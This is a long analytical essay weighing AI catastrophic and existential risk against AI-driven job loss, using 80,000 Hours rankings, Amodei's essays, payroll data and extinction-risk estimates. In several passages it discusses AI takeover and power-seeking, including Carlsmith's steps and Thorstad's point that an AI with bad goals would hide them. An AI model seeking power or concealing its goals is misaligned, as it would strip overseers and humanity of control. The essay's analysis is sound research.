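# Catastrophic Risk and Economic Disruption from AI: How to Weigh Them and Where to Put Effort

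## The two kinds of harm and the decision to be made

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on a very large scale in two ways. It could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic engineered with its help or a loss of human control over powerful machines. It could also deprive many people of their work and income. People who want AI to go well have limited money, time and political influence, and they disagree about how to divide these between preventing catastrophe and preventing job loss. Some put catastrophe far ahead. Others call that ranking mistaken, or unjust to the workers who could lose their livelihoods.

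### Defining the harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to deaths on a vast scale or to humanity losing control of its future. For example, a terrorist with little training in biology might use an AI system to make and release a dangerous virus. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that terrorism of this kind could kill millions.

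Existential risks are catastrophic risks that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An AI takeover that humans could never reverse would count even if nobody died, but a virus that killed five million people would not, because the survivors could recover. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by 80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit, shows why the distinction matters by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only people alive today, but far worse for someone who also counts future generations, because they would never exist.

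Economic disruption is the job loss, falling wages and widening inequality that AI causes. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A graduate who cannot find a first job in finance would normally try consulting or law, which call for similar general abilities. If AI does the junior work in all three fields, the graduate will not find a first job in consulting or law either.

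### Temporary displacement and lasting unemployment

Economic disruption covers a wide range, and much depends on whether displaced workers eventually find other work. In the past they mostly did. About 250 years ago, Amodei notes, 90% of Americans lived on farms. The share is now in the low single digits, and the descendants of those farmers moved into factories and later into offices. A smaller case appears in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which quotes the economist James Bessen on cash machines. They cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from about 21 to about 13. Branches then cost less to run, banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose. (Bessen allowed that this might eventually change.)

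Lasting mass unemployment would be different, because displaced workers would look for the next job and find that AI did that one too. Amodei does not expect the farming story to repeat, but not all the reasons given point to a permanent loss of jobs. Amodei concedes that the speed of change alone implies only an unusually painful transition, after which employment could recover. The breadth of AI's abilities gives more reason to expect a lasting loss. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, whereas AI increasingly matches the general range of human thinking, so it will probably also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei adds that AI seems to be advancing from the bottom of the ability range upward, and fears that people of lower intellectual ability, who cannot simply retrain, could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". Developers also look for a model's weaknesses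 and train the next model to remove them, so the gaps that machines used to leave for humans may not stay open.

Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the remaining work to humans. Amodei objects that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive, small transaction costs could make trading with humans not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low in any case. 80,000 Hours objects that AI labour may be so easy to copy that nobody needs to ration it. Both objections assume AI that is extremely productive or extremely plentiful. Much weaker systems could cause a wave of layoffs, so early layoffs are poor evidence about which kind of unemployment is coming.

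The harm from layoffs depends heavily on how long people stay out of work. In a hypothetical case where ten million workers lose their jobs and find new ones after two years, the loss is 20 million worker-years. If they stay out of work for thirty years, the loss is 300 million worker-years, even though the layoffs looked the same when they happened.

The remedies differ as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support, perhaps through a universal basic income. Ordinary citizens have some leverage over their governments because the economy needs them, and Amodei worries that democracy may stop working if they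 lose it. Two bad years in the labour market would be unlikely to remove that leverage, but permanent mass unemployment might, and economic disruption would then begin to overlap with the loss of control that is classed as a catastrophic risk.

### Ranking the next unit of effort

Many people who compare causes use a framework with three factors: scale, neglectedness and tractability. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours' technical account, defines each factor in a way that makes it measurable in principle.

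- Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. By this measure cancer is a bigger problem than malaria, since it accounts for about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. One more dollar is a large proportional increase where few dollars have gone before.

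The definitions fit together so that the units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. In *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, 80,000 Hours judges that the relationship between resources and progress is most plausibly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. If two problems are alike except that one receives ten times the resources, an extra dollar spent on that one achieves roughly a tenth as much.

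The result is a ranking of marginal effort, the next unit of money or work, judged by what it changes given what others already do. It does not show how much a problem deserves in total, and the two can point in opposite directions. All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
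| Share that a doubling would solve | 10% | 10% |
| Good done per extra $1 million | 0.01 units | 0.1 units |

The next million dollars does ten times as much good on problem B as on problem A, although A is ten times larger. If returns are logarithmic, B loses this advantage once its budget grows to $1 billion. From then on, the two budgets should grow together, with A receiving ten times as much as B. Someone could therefore believe that A deserves most of the money and still send every spare dollar to B today. 80,000 Hours similarly says that if everyone followed its advice, the list of problems would have to be totally different.

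A ranking like this is easy to bias, sometimes by accident. Narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria does above "global health", because a narrow definition can cover only the most promising part. Comparing "pathogens made with AI" with "economic disruption" as a whole would unfairly favor work on pathogens for the same reason. Leaving out indirect effort can also bias the ranking. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people and money aimed directly at a problem, and corrects for other useful work by scoring tractability lower. Unemployment offices and training schemes existed long before anyone worried about AI, and ignoring them makes job loss look more neglected than it is.

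The factors are also multiplied together, so errors in them compound. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale. It treats a hundredfold difference between two problems' totals as reasonable grounds for confidence, and a difference of less than about thirtyfold as a close call. Its scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

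### A person, a funder and a government

A person choosing a career can work on only one or two problems, and personal fit may matter more than how the problems rank. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. It advises against a great economist switching to biology, and would prefer an excellent opportunity on a second-tier problem to a mediocre one on a top problem. A labour economist who ranks catastrophic risk above economic disruption could therefore still be right to study wages.

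Fit matters less for a funder than for a person choosing what to work on, because money isn't tied to particular skills. A funder can also split its budget, and a large funder's own grants will bring diminishing returns, because the tenth grant in a small field may achieve much less than the first. The useful question for a foundation is what mix of grants it wants to end up with, given what other foundations are doing, and how to change its current grants to get closer to that mix.

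Governments are in a different position because a national budget is large enough to change how neglected a problem is, and because a government owes its citizens protection from both harms, whichever ranks higher. It can often use different tools for each. Amodei's June 2026 proposals would let the government block an AI model only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. For job loss, Amodei proposes better statistics, incentives for employers and income support. A legislature could pass all of these measures, but its time, expertise and political capital are limited, and how much the two efforts conflict depends on how scarce those are.

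### Two lists that disagree

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems. As of July 2026 80,000 Hours names seven core problems: power-seeking AI systems (the danger of AI takeover), extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Below them come six emerging priorities:

- the moral status of digital minds
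- gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them
- "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale
- AI-enhanced decision making
- space governance
- catastrophic AI misuse

Job loss is in neither group.

Despite the omission, 80,000 Hours calls widespread unemployment a serious possibility with severe consequences, and mentions a basic income and wider ownership of AI capital as promising responses. But it thinks that a focus on jobs misses "an even bigger story". Machines able to replace that much labour could also do scientific research, including on AI itself, and might squeeze a century of progress into a decade, bringing new weapons and new concentrations of power. 80,000 Hours adds that these consequences could arrive well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk. Amodei's forecasts lend this some support, since he suspects that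 AI technically able to do most jobs will exist in much less than five years, and that slow adoption by businesses will hold back the job losses.

Values also shape the list. 80,000 Hours gives weight to future generations and animals, and looks for the groups that existing institutions serve worst, who are seldom citizens of rich countries. According to 80,000 Hours, someone who cares only about humans alive today but still expects transformative AI by 2030 would plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top. If that person also doubted the AI forecasts, they might put global health first. 80,000 Hours does not suggest that either change would bring job loss to the top. It is sure that the ordering is wrong in places, and it warned of significant gaps in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025).

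Amodei's January 2026 essay puts economic disruption on the main list. It runs to about 20,000 words, and the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere around 2027, and considers what a national security adviser should fear. The answer has five classes:

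1. Autonomy risks: the country has goals of its own and might dominate the world.
2. Misuse for destruction: terrorists and other rogue actors hire its people to do far more damage than they could alone.
3. Misuse for seizing power: a dictator or a company controls the country and uses it to rule everyone else.
4. Economic disruption: the country trades peacefully, and is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
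5. Indirect effects: the world changes so fast that something else goes badly wrong.

Amodei does not rank the five dangers. He calls the economic effects grave in their own right and expects them to make the others harder to handle, since a society might have to face those amid public anger and even civil unrest.

80,000 Hours and Amodei disagree less than they appear to, partly because they have different audiences. 80,000 Hours advises one more person on where to work, and Amodei tells a whole society what to watch for, so a problem can belong on Amodei's list and not on the other. The lists also overlap, though under different headings. Half of Amodei's discussion of economic disruption is about fortunes so large that their owners control government policy, which is close to what 80,000 Hours means by extreme power concentration. They do disagree about ordinary job loss, which Amodei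 counts among the dangers that a civilisation has to survive and 80,000 Hours treats as a serious problem that should not be the focus.

### What the case for catastrophe first requires

Anyone who puts catastrophe first relies on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The most familiar is that catastrophe is the larger harm. To assess this claim, we have to estimate how likely each harm is and how many people it would affect, then make a moral judgement about how to compare a lost livelihood with a lost life. Economic disruption may be much more likely than catastrophe, and a probable moderate harm can outweigh an unlikely enormous one.

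The case for prioritising catastrophe also depends on extra effort there achieving more than extra effort on economic disruption. A problem can be large and still be hard to reduce. Ageing, for example, causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about, which counts heavily against working on it now. Preventing AI takeover could turn out to be similarly hard, or reducing economic disruption through labour policy could.

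The remaining claim is that effort should go to the scenarios it can change. Its defenders use impact weighting. They multiply the probability of each scenario by their leverage in it, meaning the expected effect of their effort if that scenario occurs, and use the results to set priorities. Someone who thinks a slow and manageable transition is most likely might therefore still prepare for a fast and dangerous one, believing that the slow one will go much the same with or without their help. Impact weighting does not inherently favour work on catastrophe, though. It favours helping displaced workers if governments have far more leverage over what happens to them than over whether AI systems take control.

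## Estimating the size of each harm

Economists can already look for early job losses from AI in payroll and hiring records, but estimates of the probability of human extinction rest on judgement because nobody can observe extinction in advance.

### Job losses so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how susceptible a job's tasks are to automation by a language model.

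They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025. Older workers have no comparable gap.

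The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of them who have lost work. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer is employed but still widens the gap, by raising employment in less exposed jobs and lowering it in more exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, while employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

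Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. Employment has also fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

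In October 2026, researchers at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found a similar pattern by combining official records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' AI use. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. That is 75,000 fewer permanent contracts in a year, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*.

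Hiring can fall without reducing the number of jobs if fewer people leave. Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports on a survey of about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which used AI intensively. Youth hiring did worse at those firms, but their total employment did not fall significantly relative to other firms. The researchers measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gaps appeared, so they could not establish that AI caused the gaps.

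Canadian data, by contrast, show little sign that AI is driving the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada's economists used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release with hiring in the six months before August 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs where AI could more easily replace people (from 3.2% to 3%). The rate also fell in coding-intensive jobs, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and the co-author Tahsin Mehdi thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. An earlier study by Mehdi and Frenette, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found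 that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure to AI.

AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start a career, at least in the United States and France. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) rightly concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms have adopted it deeply. The absence of mass layoffs so far is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once more firms do. In the central scenario from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, AI displaces 7% of current Irish jobs in the short to medium term, according to The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland*.

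### What losing a job costs a worker

A layoff can lower someone's earnings for decades, even if they soon find another job. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used American social security records to follow men who had worked for their employer for at least three years before losing their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next twenty years, men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, and men laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years. (Both figures give less weight to later losses.) For a man who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses are $84,000 and $168,000. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a large wave of AI layoffs, because many people would be looking for work at once.

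Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, 2009) matched the employment records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records. Among men with long service, death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff, and 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If the increase persisted, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. The men with the largest earnings losses tended to have the largest increases in mortality.

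These workers were very different from the people in the 2026 data, who are mostly young and were never hired. A closer comparison is with people who graduate in a recession. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) found that such graduates in Canada earned about 9% less at first and took about ten years to catch up. Recessions end, but if AI keeps improving at the work that junior staff do, the graduates of the late 2020s may have no recovery in which to catch up.

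### Estimates of extinction risk

Some of the highest estimates come from people who build AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote this after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the issue. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes and attacks the post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

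*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. The questions covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so extinction accounts for only part of these estimates.

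People chosen for their forecasting skill gave lower figures. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, spent months exchanging arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the median superforecaster's and covers a much shorter period.

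Other sceptics give reasons but no number. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, and sees the danger in a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the common argument that AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Money helps with most of Thorstad's goals too, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument leads to catastrophe only if AI systems care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that training can give a system unintended goals, but finds no example close to that extreme. As evidence that language models understand human values,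 he reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a chat answer is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would act, and Thorstad grants that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them.

Some people produce their estimates by asking themselves how surprised they would be. Others break the risk into steps and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six:

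1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave these steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. They multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the total to over 10%. Small changes to each step change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to every step (capped at 100%) gives about 13%, and subtracting ten gives 1.6%. Few people could be confident that their estimate of step 3 was within ten points of the truth.

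Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past extinctions, and skill at shorter-term forecasts may not carry over. Both groups in Karger's tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. That is a reason to distrust the 0.38%, although people can misjudge AI's abilities without misjudging its dangers. The answers in Grace's survey seem inconsistent. The researchers' median date for machines being able to do every *task* better than people was 2047, but their median for every *occupation* was 2116, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Hubinger's estimate may suffer from selection, because people who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to go into alignment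 research.

The estimates therefore give very little support to a conclusion that holds if the risk is 5% but fails if it is 0.5%. That doesn't make the risk zero, or make 1% a better guess than 10%.

### Putting a price on the risk

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or just under 6% of GDP.

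The calculation counts only the deaths of people already alive, so taking it seriously doesn't require a controversial view about the value of future generations. Jones also compares it with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded to the pandemic by giving up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend in practice depends on how much of the risk money can remove, and Jones builds a model to take this into account. One person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best division satisfies this condition:

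share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, about 180 ($10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000). With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones then lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and even unlimited money could remove only half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, and the answer moves a good deal as the assumptions change:

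| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Unlimited money removes only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. From the baseline, optimal spending falls to zero if either spending becomes five times less effective or the risk is cut to 0.1%.

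The model's recommended spending looks too high, however, even on its own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. According to Jones, this would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is that the model treats the ten years as one period of income but values a life at 180 times a single year's consumption, which makes lives count for about ten times too much relative to the cost. If so, optimal spending in the baseline would be zero, because spending a year's GDP per person would achieve a reduction worth only $25,000.

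The simple calculation avoids this problem and gives an easier test. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which would be worth it if it lowered the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Jones's baseline assumes that spending is much less effective than this, but with diminishing returns the first billions could achieve much more. The case for large spending therefore depends on how much a few hundred billion dollars a year would improve AI safety, which nobody has measured.

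Jones assumes that AI will arrive and considers how much to spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They compare a "cornucopia", in which well-aligned AI runs a fully automated economy for human benefit, with futures in which misaligned AI causes extinction, either immediately after taking control or later. They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk could not be eliminated.

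This conclusion depends on whether there is a limit to how good a year of life can become as people get richer. If there is, no amount of growth can make up for a serious risk of losing all the remaining years, but if there isn't, a rich enough future can justify that risk. Growiec and Prettner consider a limit more realistic, and find that the planner would still pay heavily for safety without one. But a planner's willingness to pay for a lower risk does not show that spending can lower it, so their result does not fill the gap in Jones's argument.

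Neither model shows whether preventing catastrophe should take priority over preventing job loss. Jones compares spending on safety with ordinary consumption for a single representative person, so the model cannot show some people losing their jobs while others get rich. In Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, machines have taken over all the essential work, which counts as a good outcome because the AI looks after everyone. The total would not reflect the harm to millions of people who lost their jobs along the way or lived in a country that shared the gains badly.

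### Both harms in dollars

The two harms can still be compared roughly by setting the value of a statistical life against lost earnings. These figures for the United States are an illustration, not a forecast. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million people are worth $3,400 trillion, so a 1% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion.

Suppose AI displaces 30 million American workers and each loses $150,000 over a lifetime. The total loss is $4.5 trillion, which is as bad as a 0.13% risk of extinction. If instead 80 million people, about half of the workforce, lose $1 million each, the total is $80 trillion, which is as bad as an extinction risk of about 2.4%.

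Research on past layoffs can replace some of the assumed figures. For someone earning $60,000 a year, 2.8 years of earnings is $168,000, close to the assumed $150,000. The number of workers is harder to source. Applying the Irish estimate of 7% to about 160 million American workers gives 11 million, though the two economies differ. The assumed $1 million, nearly 17 years of pay at $60,000, can't be based on any study because no modern economy has permanently stopped needing half of its workers.

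The harm from job loss should include early deaths, since the catastrophe side of the comparison consists entirely of deaths. If the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Losing one year of life, the lower of Sullivan and von Wachter's estimates, would then be a larger loss to a displaced worker than the lost earnings. This is probably a high estimate, because AI layoffs may be less deadly than the collapse of Pennsylvania's heavy industry, and the year of life is lost decades after the layoff.

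| Illustrative scenario | Loss per worker | Total loss | Equally bad extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million displaced, mild labour market | $84,000 | $0.9 trillion | 0.03% |
| 30 million displaced | $150,000 | $4.5 trillion | 0.13% |
| 30 million displaced in a weak labour market, each also losing a year of life | $418,000 | $12.5 trillion | 0.37% |
| 80 million lastingly unemployed | $1 million | $80 trillion | 2.4% |

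At Hubinger's 10%, extinction is the larger harm in every row. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is far larger than the harm in the first two rows, about equal to the third and much smaller than the fourth. Even that comparison overstates the harm from extinction, because the superforecasters' estimate covers the period to 2100, and most people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

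The last column treats the job losses as certain, so each total has to be multiplied by the chance that its scenario happens. If lasting unemployment on that scale has a one in four chance, the expected loss is $20 trillion and the extinction risk that would match it falls to about 0.6%. Someone who thinks temporary displacement is likely but lasting mass unemployment is not will usually find extinction the larger harm, even with a fairly sceptical estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks lasting mass unemployment is a serious possibility and puts extinction well below 1% may reach the opposite conclusion.

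### What the comparison leaves out

A displaced worker's lost wages are partly somebody else's gain. Suppose a firm replaces a worker on $60,000 a year with AI that does the job equally well for $10,000. The worker loses up to $60,000 a year, but the firm's owners and customers gain $50,000, and the worker may find other useful work. Total income could therefore rise even as 30 million people become poorer. The totals in the table are losses to workers, not to the country as a whole. They matter because a worker without an income usually needs the money more than a shareholder does, and because the gains reach displaced workers only if a government or an employer passes them on.

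Lost earnings also leave out what people value in work besides pay and the political influence that citizens might lose if the economy no longer needed them. For catastrophic risk, the table leaves out events that kill many people but not everyone. A 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 1% of Americans gives each American a 0.1% chance of dying, which costs $3.4 trillion by the same method. Because the method counts only deaths, it assigns no cost to a takeover in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control. Including future generations would raise the cost of extinction by an amount that depends on contested moral views.

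The value of a statistical life is a doubtful tool for risks this large because economists derive it from small ones. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. But most of them could not pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, or $10 million to avoid certain death. The $3,400 trillion is more than a hundred times the annual output of the United States, so nobody could pay it. As people spend more on safety, they have to give up things they need more, so they will pay less for each further reduction in risk. The method is therefore more reliable for valuing a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point, at $1,000 per person, than for valuing the removal of an entire 10% risk.

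## Choosing how to count a lost livelihood and a lost life

Putting both harms in dollars already involved moral choices. The totals left out people who might live in the future, counted a dollar the same whoever lost it, and added up a small risk to each of 340 million people into an enormous sum. Many philosophers reject at least one of these choices. Nick Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* argues that reducing existential risk is the top global priority given certain answers to four moral questions, but that its importance depends heavily on those answers.

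An invented example makes it easier to see what each view changes. A foundation has $100 million. It can lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million, or give $50,000 each to 2,000 displaced workers. Counting only the 340 million Americans alive today, the lower risk saves 340 lives on average. At $10 million per life that is worth $3.4 billion, or 34 times as much as the payments. (How far money can really lower the risk is a separate question.)

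### Three meanings of equal weight

People who say that economic harm deserves equal moral weight may mean any of three things:

- Each person's interests count equally. A cashier's welfare matters as much as a software engineer's.
- Harms of equal size count equally, whatever causes them. If a layoff and an illness make someone's life worse by the same amount, they are equally bad.
- The two problems deserve equal effort, for example half of a foundation's budget each.

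Someone can care equally about every person and still put catastrophe first, just as a hospital that values all its patients equally treats a heart attack before a broken wrist. Counting equal harms equally doesn't determine the ranking either, because the harms may not be equal. In the dollar comparison, either harm could be larger, depending on how likely extinction is and how many people lose work for good.

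Even if two problems are equally large, they don't necessarily deserve equal effort, because the next dollar may achieve more on one than on the other. An equal split also depends on how we list the problems. If we count AI takeover and engineered pandemics as separate problems, job loss gets a third of the budget instead of half, even though the harm to workers is the same.

### Future generations

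The best-known argument for putting existential risk first depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in the risk is worth an enormous amount. If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a population of one billion and a lifespan of 100 years, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average (10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup>).

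In the foundation's case, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth ten billion lives, so the 2,000 workers make almost no difference to the comparison. A cure for malaria would also make almost no difference if its benefits ended with people alive today. The argument therefore doesn't show that job loss is especially unimportant. It also depends on the assumptions that future lives will be good, that they count as much as present ones, and that allowing a person to exist is as valuable as saving someone who already does.

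Bostrom drew from this the rule of thumb that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the rule even for people who think the far future matters most, arguing that many other projects rival avoiding catastrophe in expected value. Retraining a laid-off accountant probably would not be one of those projects, but economic policy might be if the first laws about who owns AI and its profits set a pattern that lasted for centuries.

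### How many future lives are at stake

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that Bostrom and others greatly overestimate how many such lives we can expect to save.

One mistake is to assume that changing the risk over all of history is easy. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity survives them all with a probability of (1 − r)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, where r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, the chance of lasting even 100 centuries is about one in five billion. To have a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century. People today may be able to make this century safer, but they have little control over the risk in the year 500,000.

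A related mistake is to ignore the other dangers. If we prevent an AI catastrophe, a war or a pandemic may still end humanity a few centuries later. With a constant risk, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r) ÷ r, which is 4 at a risk of 20% and 99 at a risk of 1%. Thorstad uses this to revise several published estimates of the number of future lives:

| Scenario | No catastrophe | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
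|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years | 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |

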